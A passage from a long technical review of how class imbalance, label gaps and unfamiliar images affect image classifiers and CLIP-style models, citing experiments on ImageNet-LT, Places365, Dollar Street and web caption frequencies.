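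Kang and colleagues tried several remedies that leave the rest of the network alone. One is to discard the last layer and train a new one, drawing every class equally often. Another needs no training and divides each weight vector by a power of its own length:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert^{\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\tau = 1$ all the vectors have the same length. They also tried doing without weight vectors and choosing the class whose average training picture was closest in feature terms. They tested these on ImageNet-LT, a cut-down ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class and a balanced test set. The accuracies (%) for one of their networks, ResNeXt-50, were:

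| Last step | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the rest of the network | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Retrained, classes drawn equally | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
| Weight lengths evened out ($\tau = 0.7$) | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Nearest class average | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |

Accuracy on the smallest classes roughly quadrupled without any new photographs. The network's features had evidently contained much of the information needed to recognise these classes, but the last layer had used it poorly. Accuracy on the large classes fell by 4 to 9 points, because any change that makes the network give rare labels more readily also makes it give some of them to pictures of common things. Tang and colleagues measured this effect in their version of the experiment. Retraining the last layer raised the share of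 small-class pictures recognised from 14% to 27%, but lowered the share of small-class labels that were correct from 57% to 41%.

Evening out the weights leaves about half of the original 58-point gap between the largest and smallest classes. Much of what remains is probably due to the smallest classes having so few pictures. The remaining gap is far smaller on other datasets. Places-LT has 365 kinds of scene, with between 5 and 4,980 images each, and evening out the weights there reduced the gap from 37.5 points to 6. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed set of photographs of 8,142 species, the gap fell from 14 points to less than 2 with a ResNet-50 network. The Places-LT network had already been trained on the whole of ImageNet, which may have given it useful features that it could not have learned from five photographs of a scene.

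In experiments by Kang and colleagues, retraining only the last layer gave 49.5% overall accuracy, while retraining the whole network with equal draws from each class gave 46.3%, or 48.8% with smaller steps. They conclude that imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features. But equal draws from an unequal collection repeat the same few pictures of the rare classes, so the results show only that this repetition does not improve the features. The experiments did not test the effect of adding a few hundred new pictures of each rare class.

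### Minority collapse

When the imbalance is extreme, the weight vectors of the rare classes can end up pointing in the same direction. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) predicted this effect, called minority collapse, from a simplified model and then found it in real networks. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability as one another, whatever the picture shows, so it can only guess whether a picture shows a mosque or another rare class. A strong prior causes a different kind of error, such as labelling a mosque as a castle.

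The simplified model keeps only the last layer and treats the feature vectors as numbers that training can set freely, within a limit on their average size. When every class has the same number of pictures, the best solution gives all the pictures in a class the same feature vector and spreads the weight vectors as far apart as possible. With ten classes, every pair of weight vectors is about 96 degrees apart. If class sizes differ, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together as the ratio between large and small classes grows, and the angle between them reaches zero at some finite ratio.

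This happens because training also penalises large weights, a practice called weight decay. Keeping two rare classes apart requires some weight but lowers the total loss only slightly, since few pictures belong to those classes. When the ratio of common to rare examples is high enough, training reaches a lower loss by using that weight to separate the common classes instead.

To test this prediction, Fang and colleagues trained two types of network, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They kept three, five or seven of the ten classes at full size, with 5,000 pictures each in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST, and cut down the others. The angles between the rare classes shrank to zero, but sometimes only when the data was very imbalanced. For one ResNet with seven full classes, they collapsed at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which left one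 picture in each small class, and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left two. By comparison, the ratio in ImageNet-LT is 256. Imbalance below the threshold still does some harm, because the rare classes are already closer together than the common ones.

Another of their experiments separates imbalance from scarcity better than most. They gave every class five or six pictures, then raised the common classes to 5,000 or 6,000 and left the rare ones unchanged. Accuracy on the rare classes fell. On FashionMNIST it dropped to between 5.5% and 34.3%, depending on the network and the number of common classes. So adding pictures of common classes can lower accuracy on rare ones even when the number of rare pictures stays the same. It is less clear how much of the fall came from collapse, since the networks also gave many of the rare pictures common labels, which the prior would explain.

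Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out the threshold for a closely related model. With $k_A$ large classes, $k_B$ small classes and $n_B$ pictures in each small class, collapse occurs once the ratio $r$ satisfies

$$r \ge \frac{1}{k_A}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_B}} - k_B\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and features. For five large and five small classes, 100 pictures in each small class and $\lambda = 0.005$, the threshold is (20 − 5)/5, or just 3. When Hong and Ling trained a network on CIFAR-10 with these settings, the small classes did collapse at about 300 pictures per large class. But this was a very heavy penalty. With the penalty they used in some of their other experiments, about 160 times weaker, the same formula puts the threshold at around 630.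 A ratio therefore reveals little about the risk of collapse unless one also knows how the network was trained.

They also proved that the effect fades as the whole dataset grows, provided that the ratio stays fixed and the penalty weakens in proportion. The bound on the remaining distortion shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures, so going from ten thousand pictures to a hundred million only halves it.

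Newer work suggests that collapse is avoidable, at least in theory. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the symmetrical arrangement returns if training averages the loss within each class and then across classes. In the castle example, each mosque would count nine times as much as each castle. The weight vectors still merge for classes that are on the list but have no training pictures.

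This proof concerns the lowest possible training loss, which doesn't guarantee good results on new pictures. Fang and colleagues had tried something very similar, repeating the rare pictures up to 1,000 times so that every class carried equal weight. Repetition helped, in one case raising accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57%, but the full 1,000 repetitions never gave the best test result, because five or six photographs contain limited information however often a network sees them.

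The idealised picture may also apply less well to large, varied collections. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report that the images in an ImageNet class do not collapse to a single feature vector, and that some classes remain much more spread out than others. Minority collapse is less well established than the effect of the prior, because its clearest demonstrations come from small images in ten classes.

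### The order of learning

Networks also tend to learn common classes before rare ones. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that accuracy on the rare class usually fell to 0% early in training, when networks labelled nearly everything as the common class, and later recovered. If training stops too soon, a network may therefore favour common classes more than Bayes' rule predicts. The imbalance did little harm in a few datasets, which the paper connects with classes that are easy to separate. This fits the arithmetic above, since the prior hardly matters when the evidence is very strong.

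The size of this handicap depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes in the network. The classic rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each internal number in proportion to its effect on the total loss, so a group that contributes 1% of the loss has little influence. Other rules, such as AdamW and Muon, rescale the changes so that small effects count for more. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, analysed simplified versions of these rules. They calculated that as the minority shrinks, an early phase of training that favours the majority lengthens much more under SGD than under the rescaling rules. In their experiments on text, tables and images, AdamW and Muon learned minority data better than SGD.

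Kang, Fang, Hong and their colleagues all trained with SGD. Their figures may overstate the problem for networks trained with AdamW, though nobody seems to have repeated their experiments with only the optimiser changed.

Lezane and colleagues also consider minority groups that no label identifies, such as pictures within a class that come from a rare viewpoint or camera. Even if the labels are perfectly balanced, such a group contributes only a small part of the loss. Methods that give extra weight to rare classes cannot help it, because they need to know which pictures belong to the group.

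### What equal class counts leave unsolved

Tang and colleagues' data allow a fairly clean test of the effect of balance. They trained the same type of network on two selections from ImageNet of almost the same total size, one long-tailed and one with 114 pictures in every class. On the same test set, accuracy was 34.8% with the long-tailed selection and 41.7% with the balanced one. When the counts are equal, the prior is the same for every class and there are no minority classes to collapse.

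Accuracy can differ widely between classes even when they have similar numbers of training examples. On the standard ImageNet, which has roughly equal classes, Zhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 got every test picture right in its best class and only 16% in its worst. The worst classes were those whose pictures had the most varied features. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces such gaps to the features rather than the last layer, so evening out that layer's weights would probably not close them. It also reports that networks trained on balanced data tend to over-predict the hardest classes. On its own, then, a label that comes up too often is weak evidence that the training data had too many examples of it.

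Accuracy also varies within a class, even when every class has the same number of pictures. Tang and colleagues used another network to sort the pictures of each class into six groups by appearance. They then trained on the selection with 114 pictures per class and tested on equal numbers from every group. Accuracy was 57% on the two most common groups of each class, 40% on the middle two and 28% on the two rarest. Retraining the last layer with equal draws from each class left the rarest groups at 28%, as expected, because the classes were already equal in size.

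Some of that 29-point gap may not be due to rarity. An automatic procedure formed the groups, and it may have put the blurred, cluttered or mislabelled pictures in the rarest ones. Such pictures would be hard to classify however many the classifier was trained on. Training on equal numbers from each group would have helped to settle this, but the test used only unequal groups.

To describe the effect, Tang and colleagues split the features in Bayes' rule into those that define the class, $z_c$, and incidental attributes such as colour or background, $z_a$:

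$$P(k \mid z_c, z_a) = \frac{P(z_c \mid k)}{P(z_c)} \times \frac{P(z_a \mid k, z_c)}{P(z_a \mid z_c)} \times P(k)$$

The middle term can skew the output as much as an unequal prior. Suppose the training set has 5,000 castles and 5,000 mosques, and 3,000 of the mosques but only 1,000 of the castles have the same shape as the building in the picture. If 5% of those mosques and 45% of those castles also have sand-coloured walls like the building's, then 150 mosques and 450 castles resemble the picture in both shape and colour. "Mosque" therefore gets 25%, the same as when there were nine times as many castles as mosques. It is impossible to tell from the output alone which kind of imbalance caused it.

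Adding 5,000 white, domed mosques would make "mosque" the larger class, but the 25% would not change, because there would still be 150 sand-coloured mosques of the right shape and 450 similar images from the other class. A real network might gain a little, for instance by learning to recognise minarets better. Adding 300 sand-coloured mosques of the right shape instead would raise the 25% to 50%.

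## What does a classifier say about an image unlike those it was trained on?

The castle-and-mosque calculations assumed that the building's name was on the classifier's list and that the training data included at least some similar pictures. Many buildings fail one or both conditions. If the name is missing, a supervised classifier must give the building another name. Researchers disagree about what happens when the name is listed but the picture is unfamiliar. Some expect a confident wrong answer, while others expect the output to move towards a guess that ignores the picture.

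### Buildings without a label

ImageNet's official list of 1,000 classes, the *browse synsets*, includes "church", "mosque", "monastery", "stupa" (a domed Buddhist shrine), "castle", "palace", "barn", "yurt", "cliff dwelling" and several kinds of shop. It has no class for synagogues, pagodas, temples, huts, skyscrapers or ordinary houses, although it has classes for more than 100 breeds of dog.

A classifier with this list will probably label a synagogue "church", "mosque" or "palace". It may also label only a part of a building, because the list includes "dome", "thatch" and "tile roof". "Thatch" would correctly describe the roofs of many huts, but it doesn't identify the type of building.

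A classifier can over-predict a class when it has no label for some of the images it receives, even if its training classes are all the same size. Suppose a classifier has no "synagogue" label but makes no mistakes on churches or mosques, and someone gives it 100 pictures of each of the three. If it labels 70 of the synagogues "church" and 30 "mosque", it outputs "church" 170 times, and only 59% of those pictures show churches.

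Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) report in *Places* that ImageNet has about 500 to 1,200 images per class. The standard version of their collection, Places365, has 1.8 million training images of 365 kinds of scene, with 3,068 to 5,000 images of each. These counts are fairly even, but they leave out every kind of scene that was too scarce to include.

The list of scenes came from an earlier dataset, SUN, whose makers looked for English words that complete phrases such as "I am in a place". Zhou and colleagues searched the web for images of each scene and paid workers to check the results. After two rounds of checking, 98 classes had more than 20,000 images and 63 had fewer than 1,000. The team then trained a classifier on the 413 larger classes and used it to search 53 million leftover images for more examples. For classes that were still too small, workers checked the images to which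 the classifier gave a probability above 80%. This method would tend to find pictures that resemble those already in the class, so it could make a class larger without making it much more varied.

The finished database had 434 kinds of scene, and Places365 kept only those with more than 4,000 images, which removed 69. SUN's classes, as listed on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, include igloos, kasbahs, pagodas and oast houses, but each needed more than 4,000 images to be included in Places365. A rarely photographed kind of building therefore has no class in Places365, and a count of images per class would not reveal that it is missing.

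### Confident answers to unfamiliar pictures

A classifier can give a label a high probability even when the image is unlike its training data. Suppose a building's features occur in one mosque in a million and in one castle in 100 million. The building is extremely atypical of both classes, but its features are 100 times as common in mosques as in castles. If these are the only two labels and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "mosque" a probability of 99%. The probability would be just as high if the building were a granary, because "granary" is not one of the labels.

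Real networks can also become more confident as inputs get stranger. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, summarise a result by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Far enough from the training data, such a network applies a single linear formula. If $x$ is already in that outer region and $d$ is a direction leading further out, the score for class $k$ after $t$ steps is

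$$z_k(x + t\,d) = z_k(x) + t\,s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the rate at which that class's score changes. Suppose there are two classes with equal scores at the start, and one gains 0.5 more than the other at every step. Its probability is 73% after two steps and 99.3% after ten. The winner is the class whose score rises fastest in that direction, which need not be the class the picture most resembles.

This result applies to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but photographs can't be arbitrarily far away because every pixel has a maximum brightness. A photograph of an earthen mosque has the same range of pixel values as one of a stone church. The result therefore shows that a classifier can give a meaningless answer with high confidence, but not that photographs of unusual buildings cause this.

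### Drift towards the constant guess

The opposing account comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that as images become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach the best guess it could make without any picture. This constant guess is the fixed output $f$ with the lowest average training loss:

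$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for training example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the constant guess gives each label its share of the training examples. With 9,000 castles and 1,000 mosques, it is 90% "castle" and 10% "mosque", which is also what Bayes' rule gives when the picture provides no evidence either way.

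The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed in various ways:

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificially corrupted images of the same classes |
| ImageNet, cut to 200 classes | Sketches, and renditions in other artistic styles |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
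| Non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces with ages | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The tests with new subclasses most closely resemble the case of an unfamiliar kind of mosque, because the label applies but the network learned it from other members of the class. None of the tests covers buildings for which the network has no label, because the correct label for every test item was among those the network could give.

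To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the test images being test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. For ordinary classifiers, they measured the distance from the constant guess as

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,\log\frac{p_k(x_i)}{\pi_k}$$

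where $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for image $x_i$, and $\pi_k$ is that class's share of the training labels. With 200 equal classes, $D$ is about 5.3 if the network is certain about every image and 0 if it always gives every class the same probability.

The outputs generally moved closer to the constant guess as the test sets became less familiar. This trend held for images and text, and for several types of network and loss. But $D$ is an average over a whole test set, so some images could still have received confident wrong labels. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that a model had misclassified, and models tend to give less confident outputs on misclassified inputs anyway.

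The unfamiliarity score also has a flaw, which Kang, Setlur and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how distinguishable two sets of images are, not how hard the new set is to classify. A test set of only domed mosques would be easy to tell apart from a general collection of buildings, even though the network might have trained on thousands of domed mosques.

Weak scores alone would flatten a classifier's probabilities, and with equally common classes the result would look exactly like the constant guess. Networks with other kinds of output therefore provide better evidence. Some predicted a number along with a margin of error, and their margins grew on unfamiliar images, as they would if the networks were moving towards the constant guess but not if their outputs were simply shrinking. Others predicted the reward for each answer, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for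 abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for giving any particular label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining.

### Why the outputs drift, and when they do not

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a grid of weights, adds constants that do not depend on the picture, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

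$$h_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i h_i + b_i)$$

Let $h_i$ be the list of features entering layer $i$, $W_i$ the layer's weights and $b_i$ its constants. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a narrow range of feature patterns. An unfamiliar picture produces features that lie partly outside this range, so $W_i h_i$ is smaller, and this reduction grows over the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants $b_i$.

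Kang, Setlur and colleagues found this weakening in small networks tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs, and in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions. For the small networks, they also calculated the output when the picture contributed nothing to a late layer, and found that it was close to the constant guess.

The researchers report two exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail, produced stronger features than ordinary images and moved the outputs away from the constant guess. The second exception was a network that estimated people's ages. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the constant guess, as expected, but speckled noise made them higher and moved them further from it. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, if an unfamiliar picture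 of a building contains a texture that strongly indicates one class, the features may not weaken, and the network may give that class's label with confidence.

Rocha and colleagues discuss when networks converge in this way and when they diverge. In one example, small networks learned the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues in roughly a straight line, so at $x = 6$ it would predict about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that networks with sigmoid or similar units approach a constant exponentially fast towards the edge of the training range. That doesn't quite fit this example, in which the true value at the edge is 9 and the output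 evidently kept rising well past it.

Rocha and colleagues argue that image classifiers converge because their probabilities cannot exceed 100%, because many contain layers that keep the features within limits, and because images have so many dimensions. The limit on probabilities explains little, since it allows outputs of 100%, which Hein and colleagues warn about. The limiting layers don't seem essential, since Kang, Setlur and colleagues found similar weakening in networks without them. That leaves the behaviour of the features, which has to be measured for each kind of unfamiliar image.

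### When the guess favours common classes

The drift favours common classes only if the classes in the training set were unequal in size. Suppose the evidence in a clear picture favours "mosque" over "castle" by 20 to 1, and weaker features then reduce this to 4.5 to 1. With 9,000 castles and 1,000 mosques in the training set, the probability of "mosque" falls to 33% and the answer changes to "castle". With equal numbers of each, the probability is still 82%, and "mosque" remains the answer until no evidence is left and the choice becomes arbitrary.

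In the extreme case, a model gives every unfamiliar input the same answer. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tables of data, shows that accuracy on such inputs then equals the share for which that answer is correct. An image classifier that always answered "castle" would label every castle correctly but would also call every mosque a castle.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues did not vary the class balance, so networks trained on unequal classes may not behave like this. Their mathematical analysis suggests how the bias could be absent. For a simplified network with two classes, they prove that the constant in the last layer depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If those examples were 50 castles and 50 mosques, the constant would favour neither class, even with 9,000 castles in the training set. The constant matches the overall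 shares only if the boundary examples have the same mix as the rest.

Kang, Xie and colleagues' work on long-tailed training gives another reason for doubt. They traced the advantage of common classes to longer weight vectors, not to the last layer's constants. That advantage would shrink as the features weaken, though constants in earlier layers might preserve some of it. One could settle the question by training one network on classes of equal size and another on classes of unequal size, then giving both the same increasingly unfamiliar pictures.

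The classes in the standard version of Places365 are so similar in size that the constant guess hardly favours any of them. The largest classes each have 0.28% of the training images, and the smallest has 0.17%.

An ordinary classifier gives a label even when it is uncertain. Kang, Setlur and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with the networks that predict rewards, using four of the image datasets. As the test images became less familiar, the reward networks abstained more often, and their lead in rewards over the ordinary classifiers grew. The comparison understates how well ordinary classifiers can do, because a user could reject their uncertain answers. With these rewards, giving a label is better than abstaining only if the label is right more than 80% of the time, so the user could ignore any answer with less than 80% confidence. This works only if the classifier's confidence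 percentages are reliable on unfamiliar images.

### Homes in poorer households

Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, tested scene classifiers on pictures of homes. One set came from Dollar Street, a website that documents how families with different incomes live. It had 1,193 photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with no people in them, taken in 54 countries in households with monthly incomes between $27 and $14,753. The researchers left out exteriors because several Places labels could fit each one, so the study covers rooms but not building types.

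They used six networks trained or adapted on Places365. For the three with published benchmark figures, accuracy was much lower on these homes than on the usual test images:

| Network | First answer correct, Places test | First answer correct, Dollar Street | Correct label in top five, Places test | Correct label in top five, Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53% | 21% | 83% | 47% |
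| ResNet-18 | 55% | 32% | 85% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | 55% | 33% | 85% | 62% |

The networks' accuracy rose with family income, and their uncertainty fell. Greene and colleagues chose nine labels that would be offensive for someone's home: "slum", "ruin", "junkyard", "landfill", "jail cell", "burial chamber", "catacomb", "cemetery" and "mausoleum". At least one of these was among the top five labels, though not necessarily first, for 27% of images. This happened more often for poorer families and less developed countries.

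They also collected 118,690 Airbnb pictures from 219 countries and territories, keeping only the cheaper half of the listings in each region. The pattern was similar but weaker, even though owners want these rooms to look attractive. Offensive labels were about 5 percentage points more common in the least developed countries than in the most developed. In nearly 800,000 Airbnb pictures from the United States, those from poorer counties also had higher uncertainty and more offensive labels, but the differences were tiny. Income, race and the other census variables together explained less than 1% of the variation in uncertainty.

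Uncertainty was higher where accuracy was lower. The correlation between them across continents was −0.99, although this is based on only four averages. This pattern does not fit confident extrapolation well, because confident extrapolation predicts that the networks would give wrong answers with high confidence.

Drift towards the constant guess fits better, but only partly. Greene and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when a network is certain and about 8.5 bits when all 365 labels are equally likely. The average for Airbnb pictures was 3.09 bits in the most developed countries and 3.23 bits in the least developed, equivalent to choosing among 8.5 and 9.4 equally likely labels respectively. The outputs moved slightly in the predicted direction but stayed far from a guess that ignores the picture. The Dollar Street pictures would be a harder test, and the distance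 formula above could be applied to them directly.

Drift also does not explain the offensive labels. If the networks learned from the standard version of Places365, the constant guess does not favor "slum" or "ruin". Five labels drawn at random from the 365 would include at least one of the nine offensive labels about 12% of the time. Uncertainty could therefore produce some of these labels by chance, but not 27%, assuming that figure is an average over the networks.

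The most likely explanation is that the networks still detected features in the pictures, but those features were associated with the wrong class. Bare walls, rough plaster or a dirt floor may be common in training images of slums and ruins but rare in those of kitchens and bedrooms. The problem would then be too little variety within classes of roughly equal size, much like having too few sand-coloured mosques. Zhou and colleagues tried to collect varied images by combining each search term with 696 English adjectives, but searches such as "romantic bedroom" and "messy kitchen" don't necessarily find poorer homes.

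Greene and colleagues call for more inclusive training data, but they did not measure how many poor households appear in Places or retrain a network with more of them. Other differences between rich and poor homes could also contribute. For example, photos of poorer homes may be darker, and a room where a family cooks, eats and sleeps has no single correct label.

The study also used CLIP to compare each picture with 20 positive words, such as "joy", and 20 negative ones. Pictures of richer homes matched the positive words slightly better. This is hard to attribute to bias alone, because one of the negative words was "poverty", which may have accurately described the poorer homes.

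GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM, offers a rough check on how much the fixed list matters. Greene and colleagues asked it for a single category for each place but gave it no list to choose from. On the Dollar Street pictures, its answers varied with the country's level of development:

| Level of development | Correct | Vague, such as "room" | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% |
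| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4V rarely gave offensive answers but often gave vague ones. This would be expected if the fixed list had forced the Places networks to choose an unsuitable label. But GPT-4V also learned from different data, and the researchers note that its makers may have trained it to avoid offensive terms. Vague answers do not explain the whole accuracy gap, either. If they were counted as wrong, the other errors still came to 20% in the least developed countries and 4% in the most developed.

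## Do models trained on captions inherit the imbalance?

Image-text models such as CLIP let the user include "synagogue" among the candidate names, so the model does not have to label a synagogue as a church. But it must still have learned what the word means from web captions, which mention some things millions of times and others almost never. On average, these models recognise rarely mentioned things less well. It is much less clear that they label rare things as common ones, as supervised classifiers tend to.

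### Counting without labels

For a supervised classifier, a concept's frequency is the number of training images with that label. Concepts are harder to count in captions, which weren't written as labels and may not name what the image shows. One photograph of a mosque may have the caption "Central Mosque at dusk" and another "Day 4 of our trip".

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often concepts appear in captions and in pictures. They reduced the nouns in each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by word. If a concept's name had several words, they took the captions that contained all of them, so "a castle above the sand" would count as a sand castle. They then used an image-tagging network, RAM++, to identify the concepts in each picture. Their main figure for a concept is the number of pairs in which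 both the caption and the picture contain it.

Captions often share no concept with their pictures. This was true of 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M, a collection from Flickr, but only 5% of those in LAION-400M, whose makers had filtered the pairs with CLIP.

The tagger is itself a trained network, so it probably misses some atypical pictures. If it fails to recognise an earthen mosque, the picture isn't counted under "mosque", even when the caption is right. The counts are therefore better for comparing whole concepts than for measuring the variety within each one.

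In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched only the captions, which cut the download for LAION-400M from about 10 terabytes to 60 gigabytes. Their main concern was that one thing can have several names, such as "sneaker", "running shoe" and "trainer", so they asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each concept and searched for all of them. This found more captions but also more wrong ones, since a search for "tiger" also returns tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. They then had Llama 2 compare each caption with a definition of the concept and discard those that meant something else. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions it kept were right, based on a sample of 32 pairs per concept.

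In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted concepts with simpler rules. They took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and excluded captions containing certain words, such as "truck" for the animal "ram". Their counts still agreed closely with those of Parashar and colleagues for most sets of concepts, except a set of textures, whose names are more ambiguous. So the ranking of concepts from common to rare seems fairly reliable, even if any single count could be far off.

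### Ten times the images for the same gain

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 datasets that people use to test models: 17 for classification, 2 for matching images with captions and 8 for generating images from text. They counted the concepts in five training collections with between 3 million and 400 million pairs, then compared the counts with the results of 34 models, of which 10 were CLIP models and 24 were image generators. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line as frequency grew exponentially:

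$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test.

Suppose a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after training on 100 images of it, and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in images. It would then reach 40% at 1,000 images, 50% at 10,000 and 60% at 100,000. Going from 30% to 40% takes 900 more images, while going from 50% to 60% takes 90,000 more. Doubling the number of images adds about 3 points, whether the concept is common or rare.

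Udandarao and colleagues emphasise how wasteful this is. CLIP is famous for "zero-shot" classification, which means naming things without any training examples for the task. They argue that the term is misleading because the web data already contained examples. The same trend is fairly encouraging for rare things, though. If frequency really causes the difference, 900 well-chosen images would help as much with a rare kind of building as 90,000 would with a common one.

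The pattern held for CLIP models of several designs, whether the researchers counted concepts in captions, pictures, or both. Results for the image generators fell along a similar line. These were measured mainly with an automatic score for how attractive the pictures looked, which is a poor test of whether they showed the right thing, but human ratings and a measure of fit to the prompt gave similar results.

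For all of these lines, the researchers sorted the concepts into bins by frequency and plotted the mean of each bin, which hides how much the concepts within a bin differ. Some of the lines also dip slightly among the most common concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), which proposes a way to sample rare concepts more often during training, sorted ImageNet's classes into 25 bins by their frequency in LAION-400M. Accuracy generally rose with frequency there too, but some very common classes did poorly.

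This correlation could have other causes. Common concepts might do well only because the training data contain pictures very similar to the test pictures. To check, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million pairs from LAION and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Models trained on the other 150 million were much less accurate, but the line remained. They also found the same kind of line in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

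Neither experiment changes the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same. Rare concepts may be hard for other reasons, such as that many are species that differ from their relatives only in small details. The artificial data are partial evidence against this explanation, since a different mix of concepts should weaken the trend if difficulty were the whole cause. However, an image generator trained on web data may draw rare things badly, and a model trained on its pictures would then learn them badly too.

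To test rare concepts, the researchers chose the 290 that were least frequent across the collections, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They gathered 130,000 web images of these concepts and checked the labels by hand. On the resulting test, called "Let It Wag!", 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Choosing among 290 names should be easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, so the raw difference may understate the effect of rarity, or of whatever accompanies it. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrows as models improve.

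Mostly the same concepts are rare in every collection, even though the collections have different sources and filters. When the researchers compared concept frequencies across four collections, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. More than two thirds of the concepts hardly appeared, relative to the size of the collection. Another dataset built from the web will therefore probably have the same gaps.

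### The same picture under a commoner name

Parashar and colleagues found a similar relationship on ImageNet and eight other test sets. CLIP models classify 60% to 80% of ImageNet images correctly overall, but less than 10% in each of more than ten classes, such as the night snake. In their tests, GPT-4V and LLaVA, another VLM, also failed to recognise a night snake.

The researchers then changed only the class names in the prompts. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but "ATM" is about ten times as frequent in LAION's web captions. The model recognised more of the same photographs when the prompt used "ATM". Across nine test sets, replacing each class name with its most frequent synonym gave better average accuracy than prompts that people or language models had written with much more effort. The researchers had to screen the synonyms because ChatGPT suggested some that were too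 broad, such as "big cat" for "tiger", which a model could easily confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat".

Only the name changes in this comparison, while the model and the photographs stay the same, so it is about as close as the caption studies come to an experiment on frequency. The image encoder had evidently learned what cash machines look like, but the text encoder had seldom processed the name "cash machine". A model can therefore fail on a concept because its name is rare, even if pictures of it are plentiful. Using a more common name helps only if one exists. "Yurt" is presumably a better prompt than "ger", the Mongolian word for the same tent, but the small earthen mosques of northern Côte d'Ivoire probably have no popular synonym.

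Parashar and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier as a new last step, using features from the unchanged image encoder. For each class, they picked the same number of LAION images, for example 500, whose captions best matched the names of the class. They then combined the classifier's scores with those based on the class names. This beat the best earlier method of the kind, with 1/400 of the storage and 1/10,000 of the training time. Kang, Xie and colleagues had seen something similar when they retrained the last layer of supervised classifiers.

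Many concepts don't have 500 images to retrieve. MetaCLIP's makers tried to balance their data by collecting up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each of 500,000 search terms, but Parashar and colleagues found that over half of the terms had fewer than 50. Picking the captions closest to the class average may also favour typical examples, which would do little to improve coverage.

### Do the common names absorb the errors?

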